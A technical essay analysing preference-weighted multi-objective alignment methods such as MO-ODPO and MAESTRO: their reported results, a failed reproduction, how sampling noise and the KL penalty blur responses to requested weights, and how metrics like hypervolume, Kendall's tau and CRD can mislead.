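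A more gradual change requires responses between the refusal and the full answer. A careful answer that scores 0.7 on both objectives beats the refusal when harmlessness has a weight below 0.7, and it beats the full answer when that weight is above 0.3, so it wins both comparisons between 0.3 and 0.7. With many kinds of response, the preferences flip at many different weights, and the policy can change in small steps. But the model has to produce these responses itself, because the labels can only rank what it samples.

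The Dirichlet setting determines how often each side of a flip appears in training. For the pair that flips at 1/3, the second response wins in 39% of draws at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 5. A pair that flips at a weight of 0.1 gets its rarer label about once in 1,000 draws at α = 5, so the model would have almost no chance to learn that requests on that side of the flip call for the other response.

### The original experiments

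Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two tasks. In the first, the model answered prompts from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and reward models trained on the same dataset scored helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, the model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. One reward model scored overall quality and favored comprehensive summaries, while the other scored whether the summary followed from the post and favored short ones. The policies were the XS and XXS sizes of Google's PaLM 2, both already trained to follow instructions.

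Three of the baselines, together with MO-ODPO, cover every combination of two training algorithms and two ways of supplying the weights.

| | Weights in the prompt | Averaged specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | MO-ODPO | ODPO Soups |
| Reinforcement learning | P-MORL | Rewarded Soups |

Here, P-MORL used numerical weights instead of its original on-or-off ones. RiC was the fourth baseline. The prompt methods trained for two epochs (passes over the prompts) and each specialist trained for one, so the total amounts of training were similar.

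Gupta and colleagues evaluated each method at 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1. On both tasks and with both model sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of P-MORL, Rewarded Soups and RiC. It did not dominate the front of ODPO Soups, whose specialists scored highest on each single objective. But each specialist did poorly on the objective it wasn't trained for, and the trade-offs between the specialists were worse than MO-ODPO's. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over Rewarded Soups, and putting the weights in the prompt seems to help mainly with compromises between the objectives. MO-ODPO also responded to the weights more evenly than P-MORL, which received them in the same form.

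On TL;DR, MO-ODPO took time to develop this responsiveness. After one epoch, it already had higher rewards than RiC, but its results for the 11 trade-offs were close together. They spread out considerably with further training. RiC's front was wide from early on and then stopped improving.

Separate models trained with online DPO for five fixed weightings did about as well as the single MO-ODPO model, but used 2.5 times the training budget. This is good evidence that one model can handle all the weightings with little loss in performance. MODPO, which learns from fixed data, had a strong Pareto front on Anthropic-HH but a poor one on TL;DR. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the poor result on TL;DR arose because the datasets used for the two summary rewards were too different.

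Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO and each baseline, because a policy can learn to exploit its own reward models. The objectives were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, in either order. A response won only if, in both presentation orders, Gemini preferred it on one objective and rated it at least equal on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'. The gains were larger on Anthropic-HH than on TL;DR, and its win rate was lowest against P-MORL. This supports the claim that MO-ODPO's responses are better, but it's weak evidence that they follow the weights, since a response that is better on both objectives wins whatever weights the user requested. On TL;DR, Gemini rated the summaries' conciseness instead of their faithfulness to the post.

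In one example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, P-MORL's response suggested a fake résumé with made-up qualifications, while MO-ODPO's advised against the idea and listed the risks. With 0.8 on harmlessness, both responses were refusals, and MO-ODPO's added a warning about fines and prison. Gupta and colleagues present MO-ODPO's first response as both helpful and harmless. It is clearly the better one, though a user might wonder how the 0.8 weight on helpfulness affected it.

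Response length explains part of MO-ODPO's lead. Gupta and colleagues tried subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 50 extra tokens lowered the reward by 0.1 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. With this penalty, MO-ODPO still had the best front, but the methods were much closer together. MO-ODPO also stayed ahead when they adjusted the rewards for distance from the reference model, while P-MORL fell behind Rewarded Soups. The published formula for that adjustment adds the distance to the reward instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a misprint.

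The results were sensitive to the Dirichlet parameter α, and the best values were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR. On Anthropic-HH, low values produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while higher values made it more steerable. On TL;DR, higher values made nearly all the summaries reflect about the same trade-off. The flip points may explain why. Extreme weights, which are more common at low α, mostly reward the two extreme kinds of response, so the model gets little practice at compromise. Weights near the middle, which are more common at high α, produce nearly the same labels every time if few pairs flip there, so the model gets little training signal for distinguishing between requests.

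Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained with PPO on fixed Dirichlet distributions. Of the three values of α they tried on Anthropic-HH, α = 5 was the best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and the worst when they were humor and helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues say a suitable α easily avoids the problem, but finding one requires training several models for each new set of objectives. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training.

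Gupta and colleagues base each result on a single training run, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. The main pattern is more credible because it appears in two tasks and at two model sizes.

### A failed reproduction

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that they could not get MO-ODPO to produce a spread of trade-offs. They had no runnable code from the original work, so they wrote their own version and trained it on BeaverTails with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and LoRA adapters. They kept the original prompt format and rescaled the rewards to roughly 0 to 1. They tried three learning rates, three values of α and two of β, and chose the settings using separate validation data. The extra epochs improved the scores slightly, but after four epochs the 11 weightings still gave nearly the same trade-off, both for harmlessness with helpfulness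 and for humor with helpfulness.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the label records which response has the higher weighted score but not by how much. The second is that the starting model must already produce responses that differ along both objectives, because otherwise changing the weights cannot change a label.

The second explanation is hard to accept on its own. MAESTRO started from the same model, used the same reward models and LoRA configuration, and produced a wide front, so the model's responses must have varied enough for PPO to learn from. PPO does use the size of the scores, which favors the first explanation. But the methods also differ in their prompts, and MAESTRO's front is narrower without its descriptions of the objectives.

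Lee and colleagues attribute MO-ODPO's collapse to their setting, because the original work trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters instead of a small adapter. They suspect that the model's steerability before training matters most. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, since Gupta and colleagues also obtained a good front with the smaller XXS model. Training length is more plausible. Anthropic-HH has about 161,000 training examples, while Lee and colleagues used 30,000 from BeaverTails. If the original runs used the full dataset, their two epochs covered about 2.7 times as many prompts as Lee and colleagues' four. But the front hardly widened over those four epochs, so it seems unlikely that a few more would be enough.

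LoRA alone doesn't seem to be the cause either. Xie, Ban and colleagues used adapters of the same size to train what they call MO-ODPO on Alpaca-7B and Qwen3-8B, and it was the best of their three baselines with both models. On the safety task with Alpaca-7B, its hypervolume was 1.54, compared with 1.19 for Rewarded Soups and 1.13 for RiC. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3-8B, the hypervolumes were 1.68, 0.68 and 0.46, in the same order.

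Their version differs from the original in two ways that could matter. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on prompts that already contain weights, so the model has some experience with the prefix before it starts generating pairs. It also labels each pair separately for each objective and adds up the losses:

loss = w₁ × (DPO loss with objective 1's label) + w₂ × (DPO loss with objective 2's label)

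For a pair on which the objectives disagree, this loss is lowest when σ(β × log-ratio gap) equals the weight of the objective that favors the first response. The training target therefore changes smoothly with the requested weights instead of flipping. The two versions can favor different responses, as they do in the worked example for any helpfulness weight between 1/3 and 1/2. At a weight of 0.4, the original method favors the first response because its lead on helpfulness is twice its deficit on harmlessness. Xie, Ban and colleagues' version initially favors the second because harmlessness has the larger weight.

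This version also ignores how much the scores differ, so ignoring that can't be enough to cause a collapse in every setting. The all-or-nothing label and the lack of preparation with weighted prompts remain plausible causes, but neither group tested them separately. Even in Xie, Ban and colleagues' more successful runs, the scores of responses to different requests overlapped heavily.

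## Why sampling noise makes responses miss the requested weights

Xie, Ban and colleagues attribute this overlap to sampling. A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt with the same weights gives different responses with different scores. Online training relies on this randomness to find better responses than the model usually writes, which is why they call it exploration uncertainty. They argue that because of it, a single response may reflect a different trade-off from the one requested, and responses to different weights may get similar scores.

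### From noisy scores to a weak training signal

Suppose the model receives the same prompt twice during training, once with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and once with 0.2. If the weights change its responses only a little and the noise changes them a lot, both requests produce nearly the same pool of responses. Whether training favors a helpful or a cautious response then depends partly on which two were sampled. The model needs many pairs to distinguish the effect of the weights from chance, and until then the two pools stay similar. Xie and colleagues argue this in prose and with a figure of overlapping exploration regions, but they don't derive how large the effect should be.

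DPO depends on exploration noise, which makes the argument less clear-cut. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt under the same weights, so they differ only because of this noise. Without it, the model would write the same response twice, the scores would tie, and DPO would have nothing to learn from.

Training normally begins with overlap too. Lee and colleagues' starting model barely responded to the weights, but PPO training overcame this. Even on a pair of objectives it had not trained on, a trained policy's trade-offs covered four to five times the range of the starting model's. Training can achieve this because the weights help determine which response it favors, even before they affect what the model writes. So noise probably slows the learning of the weights rather than preventing it.

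### How much the scores overlap

The direct evidence is that, after MO-ODPO training, the score distributions for different weightings overlap substantially in both the safety task and assistant dialogues. For the safety task, Xie and colleagues generated responses to held-out prompts under different weightings and plotted the distributions of their helpfulness and harmlessness scores. They did the same for assistant dialogues with Qwen3-8B.

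They also report the determinant of the two scores' covariance matrix under fixed weights, which measures the scores' joint spread. For MO-ODPO on the safety task, it averages 0.62. If the scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, each would have a standard deviation of 0.62^(1/4), or about 0.89. Training normalizes each reward by its mean and variance in the original dataset. If the evaluation does the same, the standard deviation across the whole dataset is 1, so fixing the weights removes little of the variation.

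What a given amount of overlap means for a user depends on the spread and on the gap between the averages. Suppose two users request different weights on helpfulness and each receives one response. If the scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the chance that the user with the higher weight gets the more helpful response is

Φ(gap between the means / (√2 × standard deviation))

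Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

| Mean helpfulness under the two weightings | Standard deviation | Chance that the higher weight gives the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% |

In the first row, the weights do little better than a coin toss. The odds are even worse for finer adjustments, falling to 56% if the means differ by only 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A developer can improve the odds by reducing the spread or moving the means apart.

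A Pareto front plots averages, so it doesn't show how much individual responses vary. Over 2,000 test responses, a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.01 in the mean, so a gap of 0.2 between two means is clear. Gupta and colleagues found evenly spaced trade-offs for MO-ODPO, but individual responses at different weights could still overlap heavily.

The plots probably exaggerate the role of sampling, however, because they pool responses to all the test prompts. A question about baking is easy to answer harmlessly under any weights, unlike a question about weapons, so their scores would differ even if the model had no randomness. Variances add, so a standard deviation of 0.5 could consist of 0.46 from differences between prompts and 0.2 from sampling. Only the sampling part affects two users who send the same prompt with different weights. If the weights shift the scores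 equally on every prompt, these users' chance is the 76% in the second row, even though the pooled distributions look like those in the first row.

### Spread that the training target requires

Some overlap would remain even after perfect training, because the KL penalty favors randomness. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that grade steps of reasoning, states an identity that makes this explicit:

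−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + average of log π₀(y) over responses from π

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random it is. A policy can therefore keep the penalty low by staying random, choosing responses that are likely under the reference model, or both. The same work shows that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce.

The exact amounts come from the formula for the ideal policy, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Take the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and require the probabilities to sum to one. At the maximum, a small change in any response's probability makes no difference, which gives

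R(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

If the weights are (0.8, 0.2) in the earlier case of two equally likely responses that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), then with β = 1 the odds in favor of the first response are exp(0.6), or 1.8 to 1. The optimal policy therefore still produces the second response 35% of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds are exp(3), or 20 to 1, and the policy produces the second response 5% of the time.

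For a second user who requests the opposite weights, (0.2, 0.8), these probabilities are reversed. With β = 1, the two users receive the same response 46% of the time, and 13% of the time each receives the response that suits the other. With β = 0.2, these figures fall to 9% and 0.2%. In a plot of scores from the β = 1 policy, the two users' scores would overlap heavily even though nothing went wrong in training.

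With many possible responses, a smaller β can move the mean scores for different weightings further apart without making the scores for any weighting less noisy. If the reference model's scores on each objective follow a bell curve, multiplying its probabilities by exp(w·r/β) moves the center of the distribution and leaves its spread unchanged. For uncorrelated objectives, each mean rises by the variance of that score times its weight, divided by β. With a standard deviation of 0.5, helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.8 produce means 0.2 apart at β = 0.75 and 0.6 apart at β = 0.25, as in the first and last rows of the table above. Real scores have a ceiling, so at a small enough β they cluster near it and their spread shrinks too, as in the two-response example.

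At the settings Xie and colleagues used, though, the KL penalty seems a poor explanation for most of the overlap in their plots. When the objectives rank the two responses in a pair differently and the reference model gives both the same probability, their version of the MO-ODPO loss is lowest when the odds between the responses equal the ratio of the weights raised to the power 1/β. They set β to 0.1, so for weights of (0.8, 0.2) the odds are 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. The target leaves real variety only when the weights are nearly equal, as at (0.55, 0.45), where the odds are about 7 to 1.

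Differences between prompts could account for some of the remaining overlap, and so could training that stopped well short of its target. Two epochs on 8,000 prompts in batches of 64 come to only about 250 updates, and Gupta and colleagues saw MO-ODPO's trade-offs move apart with further training.

### Misses that don't average out

Averaging the scores of many responses to one prompt under one set of weights reduces the sampling noise. Other causes of a miss shift the average itself, so more samples will not remove them.

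The KL penalty also makes responses miss the requested weights, because it pulls the model toward the same reference model whatever the weights are. In the two-response example with β = 1, moving the weight on the first objective from 0 to 1 raises its average score only from 0.27 to 0.73, so more than half the available range is out of reach. With β = 0.2, the same change raises the average from 0.01 to 0.99.

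This pull can be stronger in a preference-conditioned policy than in a set of specialists with the same β. Lee and colleagues show why with the extreme case of a policy that ignores the weights completely. Over many training prompts with two objectives, each objective has an average weight of one half in that policy's reward, but the KL penalty applies in full. The penalty is therefore effectively twice as strong as it is for a specialist trained on one objective. To match the specialist, the policy would need half the β, or in general β divided by the number of objectives.

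A policy that responds only partly to the weights has part of this problem. Lee and colleagues reduced β in MAESTRO from 0.2 to 0.1 for two objectives and to 0.067 for three, and the fronts improved. Those runs also let the policy move further from the reference model before an automatic control tightened the penalty, and they concede that this may explain part of the gain. Gupta and colleagues also suggest, based on their own results, that prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning may need a weaker penalty to be effective.

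A model that can't yet produce different trade-offs will also miss the requested weights on average. Lee and colleagues gave this as one explanation for their failed reproduction of MO-ODPO. In the extreme case, the model refuses every time, so both responses in every pair tie under all weights.

This seems to conflict with the idea that noise is the problem, because such a model needs more variation. Whether variation helps depends on its direction. The model can learn to trade one objective for the other from variation that raises one score and lowers the other. Variation that raises or lowers both scores together mostly obscures the effect of the weights. A single measure of the amount of noise can't distinguish these two kinds of variation.

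Differences in how fast objectives are learned are another systematic cause. Lu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and found that the easier objectives plateaued early but continued to receive the same share of the training effort. If training stops before the harder objectives catch up, the responses will probably favor the easier ones whatever the weights. A policy may also have had too little training on some ranges of weights, which similarly skews its responses to requests in those ranges.

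### When the objectives barely conflict

Sometimes there is little trade-off for the weights to control. To measure this, Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, where 50% is chance. They also computed the Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings of all the responses, which runs from −1 to 1. The responses came from the supervised fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning on any of the objectives.

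| Objectives | Dataset | Same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Anthropic-HH | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Humor and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Humor and helpfulness | Anthropic-HH | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | TL;DR | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Summary quality (DeBERTa) and faithfulness | TL;DR | 43.8% | −0.185 |

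The last row replaces the usual summary reward model with one based on the DeBERTa language model. With that pair of reward models, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and its responses were nearly identical for all weights. MORLHF's front spread out only slightly, even though it uses a separate model for each set of weights. Confusion between weights in a shared model therefore can't be the main reason for the collapse.

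The near-chance agreement that Lee and colleagues cite as the cause can't fully explain the collapse. The two summary pairs have almost the same agreement, yet MAESTRO produced a short front for one and a single point for the other.

When two objectives are unrelated rather than in agreement, changing their weights still often changes which of two responses is better. Suppose both scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With the correlation measured between harmlessness and helpfulness, the better response changes in 59% of pairs. With the correlation between summary quality and faithfulness, and the same change in the weight on quality, it changes in 40% of pairs, which is a weaker but still substantial signal.

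The missing factor may be the size of the score differences, which a count of rankings ignores. In the bell-curve example, the means move in proportion to the variance of the scores divided by β. If the DeBERTa reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a model's summaries of a post, the KL penalty outweighs the small possible gains, and the weights have little effect even though the rankings differ. The agreement figures may also be misleading if they compare responses to different prompts, because training only ranks responses to the same prompt.

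### An experiment that would isolate the noise

Xie and colleagues' plots show that MO-ODPO's scores overlap across weightings. Their claim that exploration noise causes the misses rests on a comparison with their own method, which adds a mutual-information term to the loss and produces both narrower distributions and a better match. But that term directly trains the model to make its responses depend on the weights. It should move the distributions apart even if noise wasn't causing the misses, so the comparison can't show whether the narrower distributions caused the better match.

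Neither group ran an experiment that varied only the noise. The natural way to do this is to change the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random. Gupta and colleagues don't report the temperature they used, and Xie and colleagues' list of settings doesn't include one. Retraining MO-ODPO at several temperatures, with everything else fixed, would test the argument more directly. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a lower temperature also makes the two responses in each pair more alike, which gives DPO less to compare.

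Two checks need no retraining. Sampling twenty responses to each test prompt under the same requested weights would separate sampling noise from differences between prompts. Regenerating the test responses at a temperature near zero would show how much of the overlap remains without that noise.

Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily fix the problem, though. In the hunting example, where the only options are a refusal and a full answer, the ideal policy with β = 0.2 refuses 62% of the time at a harmlessness weight of 0.55. At a temperature near zero, it would always refuse, so a user who asked for 55% harmlessness would get the same refusals as one who asked for 100%.

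## How a match between weights and outputs is measured

Most published comparisons use the same basic test. Researchers pick a fixed set of weightings, have the model answer every test prompt under each one, and score the responses with the reward models. They then average each score over the prompts, which gives an average reward vector r̄(w) for each weighting w. For two objectives, the usual set has 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, so a method's front has 11 points.

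For three objectives, Lee and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use different sets of 13 weightings. Lee and colleagues include some that put weight on two objectives and none on the third. Xie and colleagues use the three weightings that put all the weight on one objective, the equal weighting, and nine in between, so they never test equal weight on helpfulness and humor with none on harmlessness. Both sets are sparse compared with a full grid in steps of one tenth, which has 66 weightings. Both groups also stop responses at 128 tokens, as do He and colleagues on assistant tasks, so the reward models may score only the start of a thorough answer.

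He and colleagues trained MOC on the same 11 weightings they tested it on. To check that it had learned more than those 11 cases, they also tested it on four random sets of new weightings. They point out that every new weighting lies between ones the model was trained on, so this tests interpolation.

### Seven metrics and four toy policies

Papers usually summarize a front with a few numbers. These are the ones in the three studies above.

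| Metric | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (HV) | Size of the region between a reference point z and the front | Higher |
| Mean inner product (MIP) | Average of w·r̄(w) over the weightings | Higher |
| Kendall's tau | (Pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs | Higher |
| Mean pairwise distance | Average of ‖r̄(w) − r̄(w′)‖ over all pairs of weightings | Higher |
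| Minimum scalarized return | Smallest w·r̄(w) | Higher |
| Preference gap | Largest w·r̄(w) − smallest w·r̄(w) | Lower |
| Conditional reward dispersion (CRD) | Average over weightings of det Cov(r given w) | Lower |

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area covered by a set of rectangles. Each rectangle has one corner at z and the opposite corner at one of the points r̄(w), and overlapping parts count once.

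Kendall's tau compares two rankings. He and colleagues rank the weightings by how much weight they put on the first objective, and rank the outputs by the angle

θ = 90° − arctan[ (r̄₂ − z₂) / (r̄₁ − z₁) ]

which grows as the scores lean toward the first objective. A pair of weightings is in the right order if the one with more weight on the first objective also has the larger angle.

Four made-up policies show what these metrics can detect. The table gives their scores under three weightings.

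| Policy | w = (0, 1) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 0.2) |
| B | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| C | (1, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.2, 1) |
| D | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1) or (1, 0.2), by coin flip | (1, 0.2) |

A follows the weights, and B ignores them. C is A with the two end weightings swapped, so it does the opposite of what the user requests. D flips a coin when a user asks for balance, and its average is then (0.6, 0.6). The policies are otherwise deterministic.

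| Metric | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HV from (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| MIP | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Minimum scalarized return | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Preference gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CRD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up vertical slices from left to right gives A a hypervolume of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.61. C has the same hypervolume because the calculation uses only the set of points, not the weights that produced them. Mean pairwise distance also ignores the weights, so a model could reverse every request without changing either measure.

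B, the policy that ignores the weights, scores higher on both hypervolume and MIP. Whether this is a fault in the metrics depends on what the weights mean. If they express how much a user values each objective, B serves users better. A user with equal weights gets a weighted score of 0.95 instead of 0.70, and users at the two ends lose only 0.05. If the weights are a target direction, B misses two of the three requests. He and colleagues take the second view, so they use Kendall's tau alongside hypervolume.

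### Separating quality from responsiveness

MIP mixes two things that a reader would want to see separately. For any set of weightings, it equals

sum over objectives of (average weight × average score) + sum over objectives of Cov(weight, score)

The first part measures how high the scores are overall, and the second measures how much each score rises with its own weight. The parts are 0.63 and 0.27 for A, 0.95 and 0 for B, and 0.63 and −0.27 for C, where the negative value reflects the reversal. Computing the second part requires no new responses, so it would be easy to add to any results table that already includes MIP. However, it doesn't distinguish D from A, since both get 0.27, and its value depends on the scale of the rewards.

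A method's rank can also depend on which metric is reported when real models are compared. Of the five methods that Lee and colleagues compared on summaries, Panacea had the highest MIP but the lowest hypervolume and the worst minimum scalarized return.

Kendall's tau measures responsiveness directly, but it depends only on the order of the scores. A policy that scores (0.69, 0.71), (0.70, 0.70) and (0.71, 0.69) under the three weightings gets a perfect 1, just as A does, although no user would notice the difference between settings. With 11 weightings there are 55 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order lowers tau to 0.96. Most methods in He and colleagues' comparison scored above 0.9, so tau can do little to distinguish them.

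A perfect tau is also weaker evidence of a match when fewer weightings are tested. He et al. tested MORLHF at five weightings and MOC at 11, and both got a tau of 1. A random ordering would get that score once in 120 tries with five weightings, but once in about 40 million tries with 11.

Even the order of the points by angle can depend on the reference point. Suppose weighting A gives scores of (0.1, 0.2) and weighting B gives (0.6, 1.0). Measured from (0, 0), B leans further toward the first objective, because 0.6/1.0 is more than 0.1/0.2. Measured from (−2, −2), the point in He and colleagues' published code, A leans further, because 2.1/2.2 is more than 2.6/3.0. This can only happen when one point dominates the other, so it shouldn't affect a front with no dominated points. With three objectives, there is no single angle to rank.

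### The worst-served user

Lee and colleagues add the minimum scalarized return and the preference gap because a policy can have a good average return and still do badly at some weightings. They warn that the gap can be small because the policy's outputs don't depend on the weights; B is the extreme case, with a gap of zero. They therefore advise reading the gap together with the minimum return and the front.

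Another problem with both metrics is that some requests have lower weighted scores even when the policy is perfect. If the front is a quarter circle of radius 1, the best possible w·r is the length of the vector w, which is 1 at the two ends and 0.71 at equal weights. An ideal policy would thus have a gap of 0.29, and the user who asked for equal weights would count as the worst served.

Which user is worst served also depends on where each reward's zero is set. A's weighted scores are 1, 0.7 and 1, so the middle user is worst served. Adding 1 to every score on the first objective changes them to 1, 1.2 and 2, so the user at (0, 1) is now worst served. MIP also changes, but by the same amount for every method, so the ranking of methods by MIP stays the same.

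A fairer measure would subtract each weighted score from the best score achievable with the same weights. In Lee and colleagues' theory, a policy is nearly optimal if this shortfall is small for every set of weights. Nobody knows the best achievable score exactly, but training a separate model for each set of weights provides an estimate.

### Average scores and individual responses

D scores slightly lower than A on hypervolume and MIP only because its coin flip gives an average of (0.6, 0.6) at equal weights instead of (0.7, 0.7). If D flipped between (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.4), it would match A on that average and on every metric in the table, even though users who asked for balance would never get a balanced output.

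MIP depends only on the mean scores, because the average of w·r over many responses equals the dot product of w and the average r. Making a model's responses less variable therefore can't raise its MIP unless the means also change. Xie and colleagues interpret a higher MIP as evidence that responses follow the weights more closely. This can be true of the average scores even when the scores of individual responses vary widely.

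Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has long distinguished two ways to evaluate a policy with random outcomes. With a utility function u that turns a reward vector into a single value, they are

scalarized expected return (SER) = u(average of r)

expected scalarized return (ESR) = average of u(r)

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes SER as the more common criterion in that field and ESR as the more common one in game theory. For a linear utility, such as w·r, both criteria lead to the same policies. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that for a nonlinear utility, the best policy can depend on which criterion a developer chooses.

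The utility of a policy's average scores can be very different from the average utility of its individual responses. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's average return is 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet the first policy's utility is zero in every episode. D is a milder example. Suppose a user who asks for balance cares only about the lower of the two scores. The utility of D's average is then 0.6, but each of D's responses has a utility of 0.2. A's utility is 0.7 under both calculations.

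The appropriate criterion depends on who bears the outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment with side effects, where each patient cares about their own result rather than the average over patients. A person who sends one question to a chatbot is in the same position. A company that wants a certain overall refusal rate across millions of conversations has reason to look at the average.

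Many reinforcement learning algorithms can't optimize ESR, because a nonlinear utility of the total reward doesn't split into separate terms for the immediate reward and later rewards. This is much less of an obstacle when evaluating language models, because each response is scored once, when it is complete. A researcher can therefore apply any utility to each response's scores before averaging.

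If the weights specify a target point t, one natural choice is the squared distance from it. Its average splits into two parts:

average of ‖r − t‖² = ‖r̄ − t‖² + sum of the variances of the scores

For D at equal weights, with a target of (0.6, 0.6), the first part is 0 because the average is exactly on target. The second part is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and every response is about 0.57 from the target.

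### What CRD leaves out

CRD doesn't detect the coin flip, even though it is the only one of the seven metrics that uses individual responses. At equal weights, the covariance matrix of D's scores has variances of 0.16 and covariances of −0.16, so its determinant is 0.16 × 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.

Xie and colleagues explain the determinant as the area of the ellipse that the scores form. D's scores lie on a straight line, which has no area. For two objectives with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the formula is

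det = σ₁² × σ₂² × (1 − ρ²)

The last factor shrinks as the correlation strengthens. At ρ = −0.65, close to the rank correlation that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness, the determinant is 42% lower than for uncorrelated scores with the same spread. At ρ = −0.95, it is 90% lower. CRD therefore penalizes variation least when the scores vary along the trade-off, from helpful but risky to safe but unhelpful. This is the most harmful kind of variation for a user who asked for a particular point on the trade-off. The sum of the variances doesn't have this problem and is no harder to compute.

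The size of the determinant is also hard to interpret. It is proportional to the fourth power of the typical standard deviation with two objectives and to the sixth power with three. With two objectives, a 16% reduction in each score's standard deviation is therefore enough to halve CRD. Xie and colleagues' CRD for MO-ODPO on assistant dialogues fell from 0.57 to 0.47 when they added humor as a third objective. If the scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, those values would correspond to standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.88, so the lower CRD would not mean that the responses had become more consistent.

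A low CRD does not show whether the policy follows the weights. B has a CRD of zero, and so would a model that gave the same refusal to every prompt, if that refusal always got the same scores.

### Variation between prompts

Xie and colleagues compute CRD from the responses to all the test prompts together, so it mixes sampling noise with differences between prompts, as their plots of overlapping scores do. For a prompt x and weights w, the covariance splits exactly:

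Cov(r given w) = average over x of Cov(r given x, w) + covariance across x of the mean of r given x and w

The first term is the sampling noise, and the second is the variation between prompts.

The two covariance matrices add, but their determinants do not. For example, if the prompts contribute a variance of 0.16 to each score with no covariance, and a coin flip contributes a variance of 0.04 to each with a covariance of −0.04, the two determinants are 0.0256 and 0, but the determinant of the summed matrix is 0.0384.

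| Source of variation | Sum of variances | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.32 | 0.0256 |
| Sampling | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.40 | 0.0384 |

Removing the sampling noise would cut CRD by a third, even though the noise alone has a determinant of zero. The size of the drop depends on the prompts, so the same improvement in a model could look large on one test set and small on another. Measured by summed variances, the improvement is always 0.08.

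A model's CRD can also fall because it responds more similarly to different prompts, for example by refusing harmless questions as often as harmful ones. This reduces the second term without making the model more consistent for a given prompt.

Measuring the first term requires at least two responses per prompt under the same weights. Each prompt's average still contains a little sampling noise, equal to the sampling variance divided by the number of responses, and a careful estimate subtracts this amount. With a variance of 0.04 and twenty responses per prompt, the correction is 0.002.

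With repeated responses, Kendall's tau could also be computed for each prompt separately instead of on averages over thousands of prompts. This would be a stricter test, because two weightings can be in the right order on average even if, as in the earlier example, the user with the higher weight gets the more helpful response only 61% of the time.

### Why hypervolumes differ between papers

On harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewarded Soups has a hypervolume of 0.68 in Xie and colleagues' paper, 8.79 in Lee and colleagues' and 8.91 in He and colleagues'. This thirteen-fold difference mostly reflects how each group computes hypervolume, though the models and datasets also differ.

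The choice of reference point matters most. Moving it away from the front adds area for every method, but the amounts differ enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

| Reference point | HV of A | HV of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| (−2, −2) | 8.61 | 8.70 |
| (−3, −3) | 15.61 | 15.60 |
| (−4, −4) | 24.61 | 24.50 |

When the reference point is far away, hypervolume depends mostly on a policy's best score on each single objective, where A reaches 1 on both and B only 0.95. When the reference point is close, compromises between the objectives count for more, and B's are much better. Percentage gains are even less stable. B's lead over A is 48% measured from the origin and 1% measured from (−2, −2), so a claim that one method improves hypervolume by some percentage means little without the reference point.

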